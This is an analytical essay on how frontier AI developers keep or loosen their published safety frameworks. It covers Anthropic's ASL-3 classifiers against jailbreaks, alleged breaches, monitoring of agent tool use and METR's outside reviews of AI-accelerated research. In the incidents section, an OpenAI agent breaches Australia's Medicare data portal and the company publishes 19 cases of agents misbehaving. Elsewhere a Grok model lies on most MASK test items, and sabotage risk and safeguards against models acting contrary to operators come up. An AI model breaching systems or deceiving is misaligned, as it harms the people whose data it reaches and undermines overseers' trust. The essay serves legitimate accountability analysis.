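The security scores depend heavily on how much each developer wrote down. Amazon got 74 per cent for its measures against theft of its models, while Meta got 10 and xAI got zero. Amazon's text includes nearly three pages on the protections of its cloud business, including the encryption standards. Meta may well have comparable protections that it did not describe. Missing paperwork also accounted for some of the gaps at MORSECORP, but a consultant there could identify the technical gaps as well.

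The benchmark is another reason not to read 18 per cent as a failing grade. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation can estimate failure rates from decades of operating records, but frontier developers have no comparable records for the harms they fear most. SaferAI calls its standard aspirational and acknowledges that good risk management for AI may need methods that do not yet exist.

The scores also apply to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to May 2025. Five newer versions followed in 2026.

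### The case for flexible wording

Developers have a serious argument for flexible commitments. Microsoft defends descriptive rather than numerical thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of the risks is still developing. A company that had set its danger threshold as a test score in 2024 might now be restricting harmless models that score well, or releasing dangerous ones that the test misses. Anthropic makes a related point about regulation in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), praising the state's new law for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures".

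The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a competitive disadvantage if less careful ones carry on. Where a law holds companies to what they publish, firm wording creates liability, so demanding it may simply lead them to write shorter frameworks.

According to SaferAI, how much loose wording matters depends on what a framework is for. It does little harm if the framework is mainly a tool for the company's own learning, but if outsiders are supposed to hold the company to it, they need to know what would count as a breach. SaferAI thinks current frameworks are better suited to internal learning.

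The youth of the field is a much better excuse for weak commitments in risk analysis than in governance. Nobody knows how to calculate the yearly probability that a model contributes to an epidemic, so the peer ceiling for risk analysis is only 39 per cent, and it is reasonable to leave a threshold approximate. But banks and airlines have long had internal auditors and risk committees, and the peer ceiling for governance is 75 per cent because a few AI developers have already written such arrangements into their frameworks. Scientific uncertainty is a poor reason to have no auditor, or to write that the company "may" report an emergency.

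### Compared with a CSF target profile

Users of the CSF also choose their own targets and can change them at will, so flexibility alone does not set frontier safety frameworks apart. But the CSF's flexibility is mainly in how an organisation achieves an outcome. Once the manufacturer in the earlier example has written that every system will get its approved settings before it goes into use, it can choose any software to do this without changing the target. When a frontier developer writes that it "may" update its safety case, it leaves open whether it will do so at all.

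An outsider would first need the manufacturer's profile, which is normally private. With the profile and access to the plants, checking is fairly straightforward because the firm set a specific target. NIST does not require specific targets, and if a firm only copied the CSF's phrase that practices are "established and applied", an auditor could not tell how widely they had to apply.

Anyone can read a frontier framework, compare it with last year's version, and check whether the company has published a report it promised. It is much harder to find out whether staff tested a model thoroughly or whether its weights are secure. Even full access to the company's records would not settle every question. For example, OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and an inspector would still have to decide what "sufficiently" means.

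For now, even basic information about implementation comes largely from the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on the company's own survey answers, and gives xAI the same status. It lists OpenAI's implementation as in progress and Google DeepMind's and Meta's as unclear. SaferAI had scored Anthropic's written framework at 41 per cent for risk treatment and xAI's at 5 per cent, so the same status covers very different amounts of work, and a developer that has promised few safeguards can reach it sooner.

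## What developers did when their commitments were tested

A framework matters most when a company has a reason not to follow it. Since 2025, several frontier models have reached or approached limits that their developers had set in advance, and the developers have published enough for outsiders to compare their conduct with their policies. The comparison can't prove much about causes, because there are only a few cases and most of the details come from the companies.

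### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied at the time, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic said it had to apply stricter protections if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below that threshold.

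The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of weapons information. It also offered rewards for finding ways round them. To protect the model's weights from theft, it used more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives the company more time to detect a theft.

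Anthropic presented the protections for Opus 4 as a precaution and said it had not determined whether the model needed them. But under the rule as Anthropic described it, the company probably had to apply them, because it had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. Holden Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, and later led its rewriting. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic acted because it no longer thought it could argue convincingly that the risk was low, which fits this reading.

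Karnofsky also provides the best evidence on whether the policy caused the safeguards. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) without something very much like the policy. His explanation is mostly that the work needed cooperation from across the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and make sure that partner companies selling access to Claude ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities, and a published goal with a senior officer responsible for it gave them a reason to cooperate. One CSF user had told GAO something similar about discussing security budgets.

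The timeline supports him, because it suggests that Anthropic was not reacting to a last-minute scare. In October 2024, the company published non-binding plans for classifiers, monitoring and shared authorisation, seven months before it activated them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) records that the company began putting the protections in place even though its then most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

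Karnofsky is hardly neutral, since he helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023. But his claim about the old policy's effect is more believable because, in the same post, he criticises much of that policy and says he is unsure whether resistance to this one kind of jailbreak was worth all the effort.

Anthropic did strengthen its security, but it met its security commitment partly by narrowing it. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the people its security had to stop. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. He thinks Anthropic probably met the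 lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data. He also worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from ordinary security improvements.

### OpenAI's first High rating in biology

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a tool that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the tool could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the tool as High in biology and chemistry and activated the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required before release. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had given this rating. OpenAI then made the same precautionary choice for the reasoning version of GPT-5.

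The framework probably influenced this decision, since OpenAI had laid out its preparations for the High threshold in June and used the framework's categories to explain the launch. But Anthropic had activated comparable safeguards two months earlier, so OpenAI would have looked careless if it had not followed. There is no insider account like Karnofsky's to separate the two influences.

Both companies erred on the side of caution, even though a developer in a hurry has a reason to underrate the risks of its models. This was probably because the precautions were manageable and both companies could still release their models. Anthropic has since said that it carried out ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". These cases are good evidence that a framework can change how a company releases a model, but they do not show that it would make a company hold one back.

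### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. This decision may appear to show that frontier frameworks restrain developers.

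However, the framework did not require the restriction. In a footnote to its report on the model, Anthropic states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Version 3.0 of the policy was in force by then, and GovAI points out that it had removed all references to cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed them only as a capability under active assessment, not as a formal category. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in the categories the policy did cover, such as biological weapons and AI research.

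The policy may still have helped indirectly. A company that has spent two years testing models for dangerous abilities is more likely to notice one, and to have staff whose job is to raise it. Anthropic also held its first 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. But a company with no framework could also have decided not to give the public a powerful hacking tool, if only for fear of what criminals might do with it. The case is therefore evidence that Anthropic can show restraint, but very weak evidence that its framework is the reason. The framework also omitted the ability that worried the company most.

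In June 2026, Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 did not have those safeguards and was released to a small number of trusted partners. The general release depended on the kind of blocking that Anthropic first learned to do at scale for ASL-3, so the 2025 commitment may have had an effect outside the area it was written for.

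### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI is the clearest case of a developer slowing down its own work. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra, a model that might be Critical.

OpenAI had committed to having adequate safeguards for a Critical model during development, not just at release. But the rating was only one of the two reasons it gave for slowing down. The other was a recent security incident involving its models and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Immediately after that incident, OpenAI stopped research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.

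Two measures are easier to trace to the framework. OpenAI says it required its strictest security for all work on Astra because the model might be Critical. After reaching that judgment on 7 August, it also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. The framework therefore plausibly caused some costly safeguards, while the two-week pause had at least two causes. OpenAI told Axios that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

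Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. OpenAI's pause is a partial counterexample. Two weeks is short, but a delay to the company's largest run could matter a good deal, depending on its length.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The rewrite of its framework that OpenAI announced in August could strengthen or weaken the commitments that Astra triggered.

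### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this implied commitment. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but it turned several tougher measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to keep out government hackers. It also stopped promising to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from a model able to automate entry-level AI research.

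In return, Anthropic promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It also committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards where these are more effective and cost about the same.

The first of several reasons Anthropic gave for the change was that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but an ambiguous result gives them little reason to.

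Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the later requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible", and the US government had shown little interest in making all developers slow down. Anthropic expected to lose influence over AI development if it paused while others carried on.

Another reason Karnofsky gives is that declaring a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which he thought would do the public little good. He therefore felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, though outsiders cannot check this. His account of this pressure matters more for judging self-assessment because it is unusually direct testimony that a strict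 commitment can distort the measurement it depends on, much as a contractor's score may be less accurate when a low one could lose it business.

GovAI's analysts disliked the new version at first and then became more favourable. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would break. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also said that a company that blames a lack of collective action should be pushing harder for regulation.

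Anthropic's reasons are credible, and its old policy included a clause that let it relax its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. But Anthropic removed a limit that might have prevented a release before that limit had ever stopped it from doing anything. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. The commitments that had changed the company's behaviour in 2025 were ones it could meet while still releasing models. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though any company is free to do so.

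### Revisions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had loosened its own commitments earlier, in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model with more than a medium risk. After the revision, it could consider releasing even a model with a critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches conditions to this. It says the company would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The promise to announce any adjustment is valuable because outsiders could notice if OpenAI broke it, but OpenAI itself would judge the overall risk.

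The same revision moved persuasion risks, such as the use of models for political influence, from the framework to other company policies. Expert reactions were mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure and the inclusion of risks from models that OpenAI uses internally. The commentary still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

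Google DeepMind broadened the range of risks in its framework but, according to the Future of Life Institute, weakened its pledge to pause. The institute's reviewers found that the four developers with the highest grades in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if models approached a danger limit, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

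### Alleged breaches

In October 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy, Anthropic reported that it had breached some of its commitments. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, replaced a test that the policy specified, and left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The three-day delay was trivial, but the weaker testing could have led the company to underestimate what its models could do.

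Outsiders have since alleged other breaches. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks AI companies' safety promises, and Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes its findings on several of them.

The plainest case is xAI, which published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. In a rare numerical commitment, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. About a week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher answers that lying may be more dangerous in a coding agent because it acts on its own. If xAI meant to exempt coding models, it could have said so in the framework, which it had published only days before.

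OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the company's first model rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the rating required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its operators' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler found the framework's wording clear.

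*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave much the same interpretation when the text was new, but qualified it with "probably", so OpenAI's claim that the text was ambiguous has some basis. However, if a safeguard applies only to models with an ability that the company cannot test for, the company can postpone the safeguard until a test is available.

The dispute with Google concerns its February 2026 update to Gemini 3 Deep Think. The updated version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google had committed to new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. Google later said that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which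 led Gallagher to suspect that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the newer model. She may be right, but the allegation against Google is weaker than the one against xAI, because Google had committed to evaluating the model and says it did, although it did not publish the results.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* points out that the discussion for Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026, after several partner companies had been using the model for weeks, and argues that this earlier access should have counted as public deployment. Anthropic evidently counted only the wider release to about 40 more organisations as public, and the policy does not define the term.

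The post also examines a second rule, which gave Anthropic 30 days to publish after determining that a model in internal use posed significant added risks. Staff had been using Mythos for six weeks by 7 April, but the policy did not say when Anthropic had to make that determination, so the post leaves open whether the company broke the rule. Anthropic refined its approach to such updates in May but did not link the change to the complaint. The post describes the details as unimportant for safety in themselves but expresses concern about a company that cannot reliably follow its own checklist.

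All of these disputes depend on a definition: whether a coding model counts, whether a model must also be autonomous, whether an updated mode is a new model, or whether partners count as the public. Each developer wrote the definition and then decided how to apply it. Based on the evidence from Gallagher and the post, xAI's breach looks fairly clear, OpenAI's and Anthropic's are likely but arguable, and Google's is uncertain.

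### Scoring conduct against promises to the White House

Individual cases attract attention because something looks wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often companies keep their word. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 16 companies that made commitments to the Biden administration, fifteen in 2023 and Apple in 2024. The paper breaks the eight commitments, on matters such as testing models, sharing information and protecting weights, into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024.

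The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80.0 per cent) and Google (76.7 per cent). Apple scored lowest, with four indicators (13.3 per cent), though it had signed only that July.

A company scored zero whenever the researchers did not find enough public evidence, whatever it did in private. This rule is harsh because only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, involved publishing anything. It matters most for the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well but prefer not to describe how, and others largely do not develop their own models.

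Wang and colleagues report two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 in the results. The lower figure must be the right one. There were three indicators for each of 16 companies, or 48 points in all. Five companies scored something and none scored more than two points, so the highest possible average is

(5 × 2) ÷ 48 ≈ 21 per cent.

Other scores were probably too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full scores for marking AI-made audio and images, but only eight make models that produce them, so at least six got full scores with nothing to mark. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although its use of encryption prevents it from detecting some abuse.

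Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 75.6 per cent of them before discussing the rest, but they would have agreed on about half if each had given points at random about 53 per cent of the time. The wording of the commitments was a major source of disagreement, so some of the inconsistency reflects promises that nobody could score reliably.

The study cannot show that the commitments changed anything. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for instance, but companies do that anyway to attract customers. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same problem arises with firms that volunteer for the CSF, since their practices may already have fitted it.

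### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is more recent and relies more on judgment. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators. They used public documents and any survey answers the companies gave, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

| Developer | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Safety framework grade | Answered the survey |
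|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The five developers that answered the survey received the five highest grades. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also lets a company describe good practices it has not published. The institute keeps the individual experts' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the experts agreed. According to the institute, Z.ai's overall grade mostly reflects Chinese regulation, because the company has no published framework.

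Mistral, a French developer, received the lowest score and objects that the method penalises open models. It publishes its models' weights, so customers can adapt a model and add the safety controls they need. Mistral told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection is fair for some indicators. A developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers, so it will score lower on an index that counts monitoring. But Mistral can test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing it, and can publish a full safety framework. It has more reason than most developers to do both, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish weights, and they scored a little higher than Mistral.

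Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A less concerned panel would probably have given every company higher grades. The ranking is less likely to depend on the panel, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also lead in Wang and colleagues' study. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both assessments rely heavily on what companies choose to publish, and these three publish a lot.

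### Published incidents

A framework is supposed to reduce harm, so a record of harmful incidents would be the most direct evidence of whether it works. OpenAI has started to publish one. By mid-October 2026 the record covered 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. In one June incident, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident unacceptable.

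Nineteen cases might seem a bad result for OpenAI, but the number depends on more than how often its agents misbehave:

published cases = incidents × share noticed × share of those published

Suppose one developer has 100 incidents in a year, notices 60 per cent of them and publishes half of those, so it reports 30. Another has 400 incidents, notices 10 per cent and publishes a quarter of those, so it reports 10. The second developer looks three times as safe, even though it had four times as many incidents. This problem is worse for AI incidents than for data breaches, because an AI developer can often decide whether anyone outside the company ever hears about an incident.

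OpenAI's own account shows how much the share of incidents it notices can change. Before August 2026, the company did not monitor every training run and every use of its models with tools. Most of the 19 cases date from that period, so it may have missed others. If the number of published cases rises in 2027, the agents may be misbehaving more, or the wider monitoring may be catching incidents it would once have missed.

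The Medicare breach is more informative as an individual case than as part of a count of incidents. The government did not learn of it for about three months, which was poor conduct by OpenAI unless OpenAI itself discovered the breach late. The breach provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's framework prevents disasters, because it was far smaller than the harms the framework addresses. To judge even the smaller failures, outsiders would need to know how many agent sessions OpenAI monitored in each period and how it decided which cases to publish.

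## Outside reviews of developers' own risk assessments

Pentagon assessors scored contractors on the same scale the contractors used to score themselves, so the two scores were directly comparable. Frontier AI has no such scale, but in a few cases outsiders have published their own assessments of questions that developers had already answered about themselves. The most detailed case concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Another concerns OpenAI's decision to rate its Astra models Critical in cybersecurity.

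### Testing, reviewing and auditing

An outsider can test a model, review a developer's report about it, or audit whether the developer followed its own framework. For example, a tester would try to get weapons information out of Anthropic's model despite the classifiers meant to block it. A reviewer would read Anthropic's argument that the risk is low and judge whether the evidence supports it. An auditor would check the company's records to see whether the classifiers had run on all the traffic they should have covered since launch.

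In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by ai.rud.is about the report. The company then raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". An audit is best placed to catch this kind of failure. A tester could have missed the gap by sending requests that a working classifier happened to check, and a reviewer could not have learned of it until Anthropic had found it and written it down.

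### What Anthropic reported in August 2026

The gap appeared in Anthropic's 186-page second risk report, published on 14 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company also revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. One part of the risk report covered automated research and development (R&D), the use of AI to build better AI.

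Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this, which Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes in detail. A model would meet it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company would also meet it if AI doubled the pace at which capabilities improve:

acceleration = (progress per year now) ÷ (progress per year without significant help from AI)

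At a value of 2, one year brings as much progress as two years used to. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect without much AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling.

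In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low", but with less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is, because models had reached the top of the company's best tests and the scores no longer showed further improvement.

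The company was less sure in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate there was just below 2, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

### METR's review of the report

METR, the non-profit that had compared developers' frameworks, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought that these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, and that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in public. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of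 1.97. Brinsa writes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was literally true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the difference is 1.5 per cent, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. A reader of the public report would reasonably have concluded that the company was some distance from its limit.

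This is a much milder fault than the contractors' scores that were more than 200 points too high. Anthropic had written down its doubts and shared them with an outsider. METR also didn't conclude that the company had crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. They disagreed mainly about how to describe a borderline case to the public.

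### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published a second, larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it made its own estimate instead of only judging Anthropic's. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

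The main public measurement uses an index that combines scores from many tests into one number for each model. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation it offered is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

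METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

times the old one. Anthropic's policy does not require AI to explain the whole doubling, so a share of 80 per cent would easily be enough. Whether there has been a doubling at all is harder to say, since the interval has 2 well inside it. METR measured tasks with clear answers, too, whereas the threshold concerns capabilities in general.

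People who read the same public evidence reached different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

Access to internal models affected the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Adding the internal models makes that argument much harder to defend. An outsider limited to public products would probably have underestimated the acceleration.

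### Who controlled the work

Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic decided how much access to give METR and could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

Anthropic used its right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that these confidential details could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models, and details of what might slow the research down. It conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

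Anthropic's reason is believable, because a rival could learn a lot from such data. But a company embarrassed by the data could give the same reason, and a reader couldn't tell the difference. The redactions hid much of the reasoning, but the damage was limited because METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Readers then have to decide how far to trust METR. Bot Mutiny records that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. This is probably the more serious problem, because METR has received access and free model use from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and could not do much of its work without that support.

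Anthropic could also narrow the scope of METR's review because it had agreed to the review voluntarily, whereas a defence contractor's contract requires it to let government assessors in. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That check would have been closer to an audit of the company's conduct than the rest of the project.

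### The statement of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the business and its risks for potential investors. It amended the document on 2 and 10 November, and Zinner compared the three versions.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that it had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards. By then Anthropic had also warned in the filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It cited "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a statement that it had not designated any current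 model as exceeding the threshold.

A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that the model did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The expectation is harder to check than a measurement, especially since Anthropic did not specify the future models, the size of the speed-up or the date, and its redactions from METR's report included forecasts.

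Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Under its policy, it plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test models systematically for misaligned aims, and to attack its own safeguards with the goal of finding more weaknesses than outside participants in its bug bounty programme do.

### Whether METR changed Anthropic's position

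METR likely had some influence on Anthropic's change of assessment. Anthropic said "not yet by a factor of 2" in August and declared the threshold met in November, and METR's staff were at the company for most of the time in between. Anthropic had to read METR's findings before publication to redact them. Its admission on 2 November that it had missed an earlier acceleration also fits METR's criticism well.

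It is unclear how much the outside review influenced Anthropic, which had its own reasons to act. In August it had privately thought that the speed-up factor might already exceed 2. It then built stronger models, and the published estimates kept changing. Mowshowitz cites documentation that gives a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. The share sale is another plausible cause. Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic's lawyers would have wanted to disclose a threshold that the company was about to meet.

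Anthropic's stated grounds for its decision don't match METR's main public finding either. METR estimated how fast Anthropic had been progressing, while Anthropic relied on its own expectations. Anthropic might have made the same decision in the same week without METR.

The decision also had less serious consequences for Anthropic than it would have had before February, when the company dropped its implied commitment to pause. None of the plans that Zinner lists would stop the company's research. So the declaration is only weak evidence that an outside review can get a developer to admit something that goes against its own interests.

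METR's effect on what the public knew is much clearer. Without the review, readers would have seen the August statement but could not have learned that Anthropic had expressed more doubt in private.

### Reviews of earlier reports

METR's earlier reviews show more clearly what happens to a developer's text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what the public would be missing. It warned that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

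A review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in March 2026. METR (2026) first assessed the version dated 11 February, then a revised version it received on 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the revision. The review probably contributed to the revision, which came while METR was reviewing the report.

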